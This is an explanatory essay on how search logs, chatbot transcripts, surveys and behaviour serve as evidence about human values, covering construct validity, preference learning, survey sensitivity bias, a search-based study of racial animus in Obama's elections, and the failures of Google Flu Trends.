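# Query logs and chat transcripts as evidence about human values

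## What do search logs, chat transcripts, surveys and behaviour each record?

A query log lists the searches people typed into a search engine, with the times and sometimes the results they clicked. A chat transcript is the stored text of a person's conversation with a chatbot. The term "interaction log" covers both, along with any clicks, ratings or copying the service recorded. Social scientists have used search data for about two decades. Google Trends, a free tool that shows how popular a search term is, has figures going back to 2004 (Moon and Barlev, 2026). Chat transcripts are newer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

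Search logs and chat transcripts appeal to people who study human values because users mostly type for their own purposes, not to answer a researcher. These records often disagree with what the same people say on surveys and with what they go on to do. Whether a log or transcript is good evidence depends on the claim about people it is used to support. It may be excellent evidence that interest in a topic rose last week but poor evidence that anybody wants the thing they asked about. When it disagrees with a survey, researchers therefore can't assume that it shows the truth and that the survey answers were just polite.

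### One decision, four records

Suppose Ana, a hospital nurse, is thinking of leaving her job. On Sunday night she searches for a resignation letter template, then for nurses' notice periods, then for agency pay, and she clicks on two results. The query log records her search terms, the times and the clicks. It doesn't record why she searched, and if her family shares a laptop, it doesn't show that Ana was the one using it.

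On Monday Ana opens a chatbot. She writes three paragraphs about a new manager, asks whether she should quit, objects to the first answer and then asks for a draft letter. The transcript is a far richer record, but Ana is not its only author, and the chatbot may have suggested the letter. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that in 18.3% of exchanges the user followed a direction the model had proposed.

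The transcript also leaves out much of what Ana thinks. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with a model about tasks of their own choosing, and to note privately why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. A language model then scored how well the messages covered those notes, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22 for reasons and only 2.00 for reactions. Writing the notes may have sharpened people's thoughts, so the gap between thoughts and messages could be larger or smaller in ordinary chats. If Ana found the first answer glib, the transcript may still show only a change of subject.

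The transcript also doesn't show what Ana did next. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found the same limit in a very large sample. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of sampled conversations, and that 26% of those, nearly 10,000 conversations, concerned work and careers, as Ana's did. The paper acknowledges that transcripts gave little understanding of why people had come to Claude or how they acted afterwards, and it suggests follow-up interviews.

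A week later Ana fills in a staff survey. Asked how likely she is to leave within twelve months, she ticks "unlikely". The survey is useful because thousands of other nurses answered the same question, including those who never type anything about their jobs. It leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to ask. Ana's answer may also depend on the wording, on whether she expects her manager to see it, and on social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

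In June Ana resigns, and her personnel file records the date. This is the most certain of the four records, but it shows the least about motive. She may have left because of the manager, or because her partner found work in another city. If she had stayed, the file would have shown nothing, even if she wanted to leave every day and couldn't afford to.

So the records can conflict even if nobody lied. Ana may have been worried when she searched, had no plan to go when she took the survey, and had a better offer by June.

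### Values, attitudes and preferences

Writers on this subject use several words, with different meanings, for what Ana "wants". A value is a lasting view of what matters that guides a person across many situations. Ana values time with her children, and did so before she became a nurse. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as her dislike of the new manager. A preference is a ranking of one option over another in a given choice. Ana prefers agency work to the ward if the pay is equal.

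The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". This makes preferences hard to infer from logs, which can record only X. If a nurse searches for a resignation letter, the researcher has to supply the alternative, which could be staying in the job, moving to another ward, or leaving nursing altogether.

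A person may also have no finished ranking to record. The same entry gives several reasons why preferences can be incomplete. Sometimes the person lacks knowledge or hasn't reflected, and a little of either would settle the matter. Sometimes the matter could be settled in more than one way. Sometimes the options differ in respects that the person can't compare, as security and dignity might for Ana. People who ask a chatbot whether to quit are quite likely asking because they are in one of these conditions.

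Researchers also distinguish preferences by how they learn about them. A stated preference is what Ana says she wants when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists mean, and should mean, a judgment that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics needs no such explicit definition. On either view, inferring a preference from a choice requires assumptions about what the chooser believed and which options she had. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected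 people's ratings of chatbot answers and called them "contextual" preferences to avoid misusing the economists' term.

An endorsed preference is one that a person still accepts after reflecting on it. After a bad shift, Ana may want to send the letter that night but be glad by Thursday that she didn't. A log can contain traces of both moods without showing which preference she would endorse.

### Construct validity

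Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Suppose a researcher counts searches for "resignation letter" as a measure of wanting to quit. Ana's search would appear in the log as the same words whether she wanted to quit or had another reason for searching. She might be worried because she has heard that the hospital pushes people to resign before it dismisses them. A minister's resignation in the news might have made her curious about how such letters read. Her ward sister might have asked her to update the staff handbook, or she might be writing a short story about a nurse who walks out.

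These other readings are too common to ignore, at least in chat data. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran an automatic classifier over a sample of their public chatbot conversations and put 61.9% of the English opening prompts under "assisting or creative writing". That category covers both a novelist's request and a request to polish an email, so it doesn't show how many prompts were for fiction. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 40% of messages as "doing", which means asking the model to draft, plan or program something, and about 30% of consumer use as work-related. Some entries may not come from a person's question at all. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, found clusters of near-identical prompts that they suspected scripts had submitted in batches.

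A transcript is usually more helpful than a query, since a user may well mention the short story. But it doesn't always reveal the user's reasons. When Jin and colleagues had three leading models guess users' reasons from the conversation up to that point, the guesses averaged 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to what the users had written.

Researchers usually test a measure by comparing it with an independent one. Moon and Barlev cite work by Foa and colleagues, who checked searches on topics such as sadness, stress and fear against national polling in the UK before using them to track the country's mood through the pandemic. A researcher could similarly compare each region's searches for resignation letters with the number of people there who quit. A close match would support claims about regions, but it would not show that Ana, or any other searcher, was about to quit. The searches might rise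 with resignations partly because personnel departments look up the same letters when many people leave.

### Why AI developers care about logs

Zhao and colleagues outline how developers build chatbots in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, then trains on example conversations, and may then go through a further round that adjusts its answers to human preferences. Preference learning means training a system to predict and serve what people prefer, from examples of their judgments or behaviour. Some of these examples are explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Others are implicit feedback, where developers infer satisfaction or dissatisfaction from what the user does next. If Ana replies to the draft letter with "shorter, and less grovelling", a developer can infer that she would have preferred a different draft. A company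 with millions of users collects such corrections every day without asking for them. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model rewrites the disappointing answer in light of the follow-up message, and training then favours the rewrite over the original.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Engineers train it to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. In the most common version, if response A scores *a* and response B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, so any mistake in interpreting the original evidence affects both the scores and the chatbot's training. Perhaps Ana wanted a shorter letter only because the hospital's form had a word limit. With enough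 cases like hers in the training data, the reward model will score short letters higher in general.

Value elicitation is a more direct way to find out what people value, by asking, interviewing or deliberating with them. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries of birth and asked them to describe their guiding principles, write instructions for how an AI should behave, and rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then talked with several of 21 language models, rated the answers, and said which qualities had driven their choices. Their choices correlated only weakly with what they had called important in the survey. The researchers acknowledge that the task, the models or the conversations themselves may explain this. Even so, a developer who trained on the ratings and one who trained on the survey answers could serve different wishes of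 the same people.

### How researchers get access

Most of this material sits on company servers, and what a researcher can learn from it depends on the way in.

Aggregate indices give the broadest view and the least detail. Anyone can type "resignation letter" into Google Trends and get a line that runs between 0 and 100. Google explains that it takes a sample of searches, divides the count for a term by all searches in that place and period, and rescales the result. Because the line tracks a share of searches, it falls by half if the number of searches for resignation letters stays the same while all other searching doubles. Google shows rare terms as 0, excludes repeated searches by one person within a short time, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise can produce spikes in rare terms that don't reflect real searches. The website scales each request separately, while an interface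 for programmers, which Google (2025) released in an early test version, keeps one scale across requests and covers the last 1,800 days. With either tool, a researcher can see when and where interest rose, but not who searched or what else they looked for.

Public chat corpora contain the full text of conversations. To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues gave free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and they published about a million of them with times, rough locations and scrambled internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, collected between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. Zheng and colleagues released the text with the model's name, a language tag and a flag for unsafe content, but without labels for which answer the user preferred. Anyone can read these conversations and check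 another researcher's interpretation of them. It is much harder to tell who the users are, and people who visit a free demo are an unusual group. Internet addresses don't reliably identify individuals, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chatbot use over time, treats its user-level results from WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, with caution. It also reports huge unexplained spikes in activity late in that release.

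Companies can analyse their users' private conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a last check removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see only what is left. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the team knew in advance, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. OpenAI also used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, so its researchers never read a message. This approach gives the best available view of what a service's users do as a whole, but it discards individual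 cases such as Ana's by design, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* partly addressed the lack of outside checks by repeating on WildChat the analyses it had first run on Bing Copilot logs, which Microsoft can't release.

In data donation, people download their own logs and give them to researchers. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request theirs, hand over the conversations and fill in a survey. They called the result InVivoGPT and compared it with WildChat-4.8M. Because they had admitted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, they also drew 300 WildChat users who met the same conditions:

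| | WildChat-4.8M, all users | WildChat-4.8M, 300 heavy users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,641,054 | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations per user (mean) | 1.8 | 418.3 | 460.8 |
| Exchanges per conversation (mean) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days between first and last use (mean) | 2.2 | 333.4 | 714.1 |

The donated histories are longer and deeper even in the middle column, which is the fair comparison. Donors had also typed most of their messages before any researcher approached them. The donors are a small group of people willing to sell their chat history, though the samples are growing. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 613 donors across ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 1,252 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

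Donation is also the only route that can combine different records of the same person. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used ChatGPT conversations, Google and YouTube histories and answers to a detailed questionnaire that 212 people in India gave. With this design, a researcher could read Ana's Sunday searches next to her Monday conversation and ask her about both, but would have to ask her again later to learn that she resigned in June.

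## Do people tell a search engine or chatbot what they hide from a survey?

Ana looked up resignation letters on a Sunday, and a week later she said in her employer's survey that she was unlikely to leave. She may have changed her mind in between, or she may have searched for something she wouldn't admit to her employer. Researchers who favour search data over surveys often assume that people hide things in surveys. People do on some topics, but there is surprisingly little sign of it on others.

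### What people hide from surveys

Researchers can be most certain that survey answers are false when they can look up the true ones. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reports that 74% of people in the first US National Election Study, in 1952, said they had voted, though official turnout was 63%. Some may have misremembered, but embarrassment also contributes to many false answers. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of research on topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sex, found that misreporting was common and depended largely on whether people had anything embarrassing to report and how the survey asked. People edit their answers to avoid losing face in front of an interviewer or getting into trouble with someone else who might find out. Blair and colleagues cite the review's estimate that 30–70% of clinically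 confirmed drug users underreport their drug use.

Removing the interviewer can make people's survey answers more candid. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) tested this in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* by randomly assigning recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. They asked about flattering and unflattering parts of the graduates' time at university, then checked the answers against the university's records to see whether any extra admissions were true. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

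People using a search engine have no interviewer either, so this experiment is a reason to expect them to be candid. It also suggests that a private web survey can get some of the same candour by asking people directly.

No office keeps records of people's attitudes, so researchers who study prejudice need another way to detect false answers. The most popular one in political science is the list experiment, which hides each person's answer inside a count. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. Interviewers read one group four harmless statements about the campaign, such as that politicians had put up posters nearby, and asked only how many were true of them. Another group heard the same four and a fifth, that they had voted for someone because of a gift of money. An interviewer who hears "two" can't tell whether the fifth statement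 was one of them. But because researchers assigned the lists at random, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the fifth statement applied. The averages were 1.73 and 1.96, so the estimate is that about 23% of voters had chosen someone because of a gift of money.

Fewer people admitted this when interviewers asked directly. But when the fifth statement mentioned only receiving money, the list and the direct question gave similar estimates. Kenyans were apparently less willing to say that the money had influenced them than that they had taken it.

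List experiments are noisy because only half the sample hears the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add variation of their own. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, a direct question has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and a list experiment about 4.1. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question. It also can't reveal things that people won't admit to themselves.

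Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments on topics where researchers had expected false answers, and compared each with a direct question. Some of the average differences are below. A minus sign means people admitted to less when asked directly.

| Topic | What researchers expected | Direct answer minus list estimate | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8 points | 19 |
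| Support for authoritarian rulers | Overreporting | +14 points | 21 |
| Having voted | Overreporting | +7 points | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 points | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 point | 12 |

The last three averages are too uncertain to tell apart from zero. The result for racial prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, because people if anything admitted to slightly more of it when asked directly. They suggest that either people meant what they told the interviewer or the list didn't make them feel safe enough to say more. Because the method is so noisy, they say only that they can rule out average distortions as large as 10 or 15 points in most cases, and the distortion may be larger on particular questions. Still, we can't assume that white Americans hide racist views from surveys. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz began his well-known study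 of search data from the view that many of them do.

### Counting a slur

Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, estimated how many votes Barack Obama lost in US presidential elections because he is black. He measured an area's racial hostility by the percentage of its Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained a particular slur against black people or its plural. He left out later searches because dislike of Obama as a candidate might have prompted them.

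Americans searched for the slur about as often as for "Lakers" or "Daily Show". Roughly a quarter of the searches that included it also included "jokes", and led to sites that mocked black people. Google counts the spelling common in rap lyrics as a different word, so the measure mostly excludes people looking for songs. Because Google Trends gives no usable figures for rare terms, Stephens-Davidowitz requested figures for "weather", then for searches containing either "weather" or the slur, and calculated the difference. He obtained figures for 196 of the country's 210 media markets (regions that share local television), which together had more than 99% of voters.

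Counting searches that contain one word is crude, but it can work well for comparing places. The share of a state's searches that include "God" explains 65% of the variation between states in belief in God, even though the top search containing the word was for the video game *God of War*. Gamers' searches distort the comparison little if gamers are spread fairly evenly across states. Stephens-Davidowitz found a correlation of 0.6 between states' search rates for the slur and the percentage of white residents who said in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, that they would support a law against interracial marriage.

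He then compared Obama's share of the vote in each area in 2008 with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who had run in 2004:

Obama's share − Kerry's share = β₀ + β₁ × search rate + controls + error

β₀ is the nationwide swing towards the Democrats, which was large in 2008 because the Republican president was so unpopular. β₁ is the change in Obama's result, relative to Kerry's, when an area's search rate is one standard deviation higher. With controls only for unemployment and the candidates' home states, β₁ was −1.5 percentage points. It barely changed when Stephens-Davidowitz compared areas within the same part of the country, and shrank to −1.3 when he added controls for residents' age, education, ethnicity, military service and gun magazine subscriptions.

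Finally, he controlled for each area's search rates for "African American", the rap spelling of the slur and a common swear word. These controls should reduce the error from people who look up the slur out of curiosity or swear a lot online. With them, β₁ grew in magnitude to −1.8.

To estimate the national effect, Stephens-Davidowitz asked how Obama would have done if every area had had the same search rate as Laredo, Texas, which had the lowest. The average search rate was 2.34 standard deviations above Laredo's. Multiplying 2.34 by 1.78, the unrounded effect of one standard deviation, gives a loss of about 4.2 percentage points of the national vote in 2008. The same calculation for 2012 gives 4.0 points. With other sets of controls, the estimated loss ranges from 3.1 to 5.0 points in 2008 and from 3.2 to 6.0 in 2012. Obama still won both elections, and Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that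 extra support from black voters gave him back only about one point.

### Did people lie to the surveys?

These losses are 1.5 to 3 times as large as survey-based estimates. Stephens-Davidowitz attributes much of the gap to people hiding their prejudice. He estimates that 9.1% of the white voters who would have supported a white Democrat in 2008 did not support Obama. But only about 3% of white Kerry voters told the General Social Survey that they wouldn't vote for a qualified black candidate.

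But a survey can give a smaller estimate even if everyone answers honestly. The General Social Survey had asked only eight white people in Wyoming about interracial marriage. Random errors in samples that small weaken the measured link between a state's prejudice and its votes, which makes prejudice look less important. Some other surveys compared each person's attitudes with their own vote, which avoids the problem of tiny state samples. Their estimates of Obama's loss range from 2.0 to 2.7 points. One of them, 2.3 points, has a standard error of 1.0, so its 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 and just includes Stephens-Davidowitz's figure of 4.2.

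So his result doesn't really conflict with what Blair and colleagues found. Search data may predict votes better than the General Social Survey mainly because Google records millions of searches in every part of the country, which would be an advantage even if everyone told interviewers the truth.

### Other explanations for the lost votes

Areas where many people searched for the slur differ from other areas in many ways, such as having fewer graduates, and they might have been turning away from the Democrats for reasons unrelated to race. Stephens-Davidowitz tests this and finds that Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives did not lose significant ground in these areas between 2004 and 2008. The link between searches and votes also appears only among white voters. In February 2008, pollsters asked people in all 50 states how they would vote if John McCain, the Republican,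 faced Obama, and if he faced Hillary Clinton. White voters' preference for Clinton over Obama was larger in states with more of these searches. A poll in 17 states in late 2007 found the same pattern for another white Democrat, John Edwards.

The 2012 election was a further test. Obama should have lost more ground in these areas between 2008 and 2012 if they had been drifting towards the Republicans all along, and recovered some if the 2008 result had been a fluke, but he did neither.

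These checks make a general drift away from the Democrats an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out other reasons for disliking Obama in particular. Stephens-Davidowitz mentions research which found that ethnocentrism (a general preference for one's own group) and hostility to Muslims also hurt Obama. If those attitudes are more common where people search for the slur, their effect will be included in the regression's estimate for racial animus. He also concedes that the searches might be a proxy for a wider set of racial attitudes, including unconscious prejudice. The four-point figure also assumes that racial hostility lost Obama no votes in Laredo. If it lost him votes there too, the true loss was larger.

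### From areas to individuals

Suppose that Northtown and Southtown each have 1,000 residents. In Northtown, 50 people search for the slur and 40 who voted for Kerry refuse to vote for Obama. In Southtown, 10 search for it and 8 refuse. The town with more searches also has more lost votes, so a researcher could fairly say that the search rate helps predict the vote. But the searchers and the lost voters may be different people. The searchers could be teenagers too young to vote, and the Kerry voters who rejected Obama could be pensioners who have never used Google. Taking a pattern among places as proof of the same pattern among people is called the ecological fallacy.

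In *Fertility and its Meaning*, Ojala, Zagheni and colleagues (2017) used searches such as "jogging stroller reviews" and "paternity test" to predict birth rates in US states, and explained about 75% of the variation between states. But they warn that they can't infer anything about individuals. They also cite a study by Reis and Brownstein, who found that people searched for abortion more in places with lower abortion rates and tighter restrictions. Using those searches to estimate how many people had abortions would have ranked the places in roughly the wrong order. A more likely explanation is that people search more for things that are hard to get.

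Stephens-Davidowitz makes a much bolder claim in his book *Everybody Lies* (2017) than in his article. According to Scientific American's *Web Searches Reveal (in Aggregate) What We're Really Thinking*, he says search data can act as a "digital truth serum". He argues that people hide embarrassing thoughts from each other but not from Google, so researchers can "finally see what people really want and really do".

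Stephens-Davidowitz's study of the elections shows only that the share of searches containing the slur is a useful measure of how areas differ, and that it predicts where Obama did worse than Kerry. It doesn't show what any one searcher believes. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Stephens-Davidowitz pointed out that there are many innocent reasons to search for the word. He claimed only that people with racial animus are more likely, on average, to do so.

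Another problem with the idea of a truth serum is that a search is a request for information, not an answer that can be true or false. Like Ana's search for a resignation letter, it can have many motives. Search counts also don't show how many people searched. Stephens-Davidowitz notes that more US searches contained "porn" than "weather", while only about 20% of Americans told the General Social Survey that they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Some of those who said they hadn't were surely lying, but the comparison can't show how many, because a few keen users can produce an enormous number of searches.

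Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Scientific American reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker found a steep fall between 2004 and 2017 in searches for racist, sexist and homophobic jokes, and concluded that Americans privately find such jokes less funny. He may be right, but when Ojala and colleagues applied their models of differences between states to changes over time, most of the predictions were in the wrong direction. Births fell from 2010 to 2015 while searches about babies mostly rose.

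### Do people tell chatbots more?

A chatbot differs from a search box in that it replies, often much as a person would. Whether users hold back from it may depend on whether they think of it as someone who could judge them. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort an answer only under certain conditions. They must have in mind somebody who could learn the answer and who would prefer a particular one, and they must expect to pay some price for disappointing that person. Someone typing alone may feel that nobody fits this description. (Whether people change what they type because a company or government might read it is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

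Some experiments suggest that people are franker with a machine. CXM's *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team* describes one from 2014, in which researchers at the University of Southern California had people talk to a virtual interviewer. They told some participants that a human was controlling it and others that it ran by itself. Those who believed that no human was involved, whether or not this was true, were less afraid of being judged, and observers rated them as more honest about their symptoms.

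People's own accounts weakly support the same conclusion. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 of 64 participants said they found it easier to disclose things to a chatbot, 6 preferred a human, and the other 44 saw no great difference. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on topics such as personal finances and crime. But people can be comfortable and still lie, and neither study could have detected that from these answers.

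Other results are less encouraging. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) compared people who sought medical advice from a chatbot, from a human through a computer, or from a human face to face. Before adjusting for age and gender, it found no significant difference between the groups in disinhibition, a loosening of people's usual restraint. Many people who were typing to a human suspected they were talking to a machine, which weakens the comparison between the two computer groups but can't explain why people who met a human in person scored about the same as the rest.

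People may also put less effort into writing for a machine. Developments Today's *AI Triage Has a Human Bottleneck* reports on an experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms. Those who thought an AI chatbot would read their report gave less detail than those who expected a doctor, and their reports were less useful for judging urgency. The symptoms were imaginary, so participants had nothing to be ashamed of. The experiment therefore shows little about candour, but it does show that a short or vague message to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean the user is hiding something. Bartsch, writing for the University of Würzburg, says the researchers want chatbots to ask for missing details.

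Follow-up questions get people to say more. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports a randomised experiment with 2,243 US adults. People who discussed immigration or tariffs with a chatbot gave more information than those who took a standard survey, but the conversation may also have changed the opinions being measured. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) also found that AI methods made answers to open questions in a web survey more detailed, though respondents enjoyed the experience slightly less.

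A human-like chatbot may encourage people both to disclose more and to try to make a good impression. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites an experiment by Rhim and colleagues that compared a plain survey chatbot with a more human-like version. People disclosed more to the human-like one, but their answers also showed slightly more social desirability bias. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a study of only 22 people, who said more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human, even if they knew it wasn't.

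Chatbots can also draw out true details that people later wish they hadn't shared. *Disclose with Care* (2026) interviewed 188 people by chatbot on a sensitive topic and confirmed that oversharing was common. Participants who could edit their transcripts afterwards with help from an AI tool revealed less identifying information, without reducing the quality of the data.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers recruited the participants and chose the topic. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about their own rash or failing marriage has a stronger reason to be truthful, because a false description will get them useless advice. They may also have more to lose if the wrong person reads the conversation. To find out how candid such users are, researchers would need independent records, like the university records that Kreuter and colleagues used. They could, for example, compare a conversation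 about symptoms with the user's medical file. In a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that people who use chatbots for health are split on whether they feel comfortable sharing personal health information with them.

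## What does a rise in search volume measure?

Most researchers see Ana's search for a resignation letter only as a tiny part of a line on a chart. If the line rises, more people may be thinking of quitting. But it can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what people want, including how Google calculates it.

### The Google Trends index

As a formula, the Google Trends index for month *t* is

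index(t) = 100 × [k(t) / n(t)] ÷ [the highest k / n in the period]

Here k(t) is the number of searches for the term in Google's sample for that month, and n(t) is the number of searches of every kind in the sample. The month with the highest share gets 100. Suppose the figures for "resignation letter" were these:

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index, downloaded after June | Index, downloaded after July |
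|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20,000 | 100 million | 0.020% | 100 | 50 |
| June | 24,000 | 160 million | 0.015% | 75 | 38 |
| July | 48,000 | 120 million | 0.040% | – | 100 |

Between January and June, the number of searches for the letter rises by a fifth, but the index falls by a quarter because it measures the letter's share of all searches, and other searches grow faster. The index then reaches a new peak in July. Because the index is scaled to its peak, January's figure halves, although the number of searches made in January is the same.

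Sampling adds a random error of roughly 1/√k as a proportion of the count, where k is the number of searches for the term in the sample. The typical error is about 1% for 10,000 searches and about 20% for 25, so results for small regions and rare terms fluctuate more. Google stores each result for 24 hours and then draws a new sample, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025). A researcher who downloads the same series on consecutive days will therefore get slightly different numbers. Averaging downloads from several days reduces the error, but the delay is a problem for anyone who needs current data.

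The zeros that Google reports for rare terms are even easier to misread. Google doesn't disclose the threshold below which it reports a zero, and a term near that threshold can seem to vanish one week and come back the next.

Many terms are also ambiguous. If a researcher enters "jobs" to measure worry about unemployment, Google counts every search containing that word, including searches about Steve Jobs, an example from the course notes *Google trends*. Google also offers "topics", which combine different spellings and languages and try to separate a word's meanings. Topics are usually less noisy, but the researcher has to trust Google's sorting. Many queries also express hardly any curiosity. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (Bauckhage and Kersting, 2014) cites a finding by Teevan and colleagues that over a quarter of queries just name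 a website the person wants to visit.

These problems have recently become worse. Djorno and colleagues tracked several hundred flu-related search terms in each US state and found that the number of zeros in their data jumped by 40% at the start of 2024 and stayed high. They suspect that Google changed its algorithm. They also cite a report that a change to Google's sampling in January 2022 raised search volumes, so a graph that spans that month may show a rise in interest that never happened.

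In one test, adding raw Google Trends data to forecasts of US flu hospitalizations made them less accurate than using no search data. The researchers then cleaned the data by combining related terms to get above the privacy threshold, smoothing out noise and removing long-term trends. With the cleaned data, forecasts were 58% more accurate nationally than forecasts without search data, and 24% more accurate for states. The searches contained useful information about flu, but a researcher who took the numbers straight from the website would have been misled.

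### Google Flu Trends

Flu is a good test of search data because doctors' reports can show when an estimate is wrong. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues at Google and the CDC wanted to estimate the same percentage within about a day.

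They started with the 50 million most common queries in the country and tested how well each one, on its own, tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries by this score and found that adding together the top 45 worked best. Most were about flu, its complications, or remedies for colds and flu. Their final model was

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × log[Q / (1 − Q)] + error

where P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries. They fitted it to 128 weeks of data from each region, 1,152 data points in all, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures. On 42 later weeks that they had kept aside, the correlation was 0.97.

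Google put the model online in 2008 as Google Flu Trends. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared its estimates with doctors' reports. The table shows the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness in the worst week of each outbreak.

| Outbreak | Doctors' reports | Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
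| Swine flu, autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012/13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |

In the spring of 2009, Flu Trends missed the start of the first flu pandemic in over forty years. Across that first wave, it detected only about 3% of the extra illness that doctors reported. Google rebuilt the model that autumn, and the new version did well in the pandemic's second wave. But from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012/13 it estimated a peak that was three weeks late and far too high. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

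A correlation would not have revealed the failure of 2012/13, because an estimate that is always double the truth still correlates perfectly with it. That season, the estimates rose and fell at about the right times, so they still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in doctors' reports.

One reason for the failures was overfitting, in which a model matches accidents in the data it was built on. If researchers test 50 million queries against 1,152 data points, many will match well by luck or because they also peak in winter. Queries about high school basketball were among the 100 best matches because basketball season overlaps with flu season. The cut-off at 45 excluded them, and every query in the final model was about illness. But people also look up cold remedies and antibiotics mostly in winter, whether or not they have flu. Such searches would track flu well in any ordinary year,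 including the one Ginsberg and colleagues set aside for testing, but fail when a pandemic arrived in April.

Another reason was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest further searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. By early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, which could lead them to look up how flu differs from a cold. Searches of both kinds closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. News coverage may have added to the problem in 2012/13 by worrying healthy people, as Ginsberg and colleagues had warned it could, but it can't easily explain two years of high estimates.

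Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), in *GoogleTrendArchive*, cite an analysis by Lazer and colleagues to argue that the link between searches and the world is unstable, because companies change their products and people change how they search. They also warn that people may search for a topic because Google has listed it as trending.

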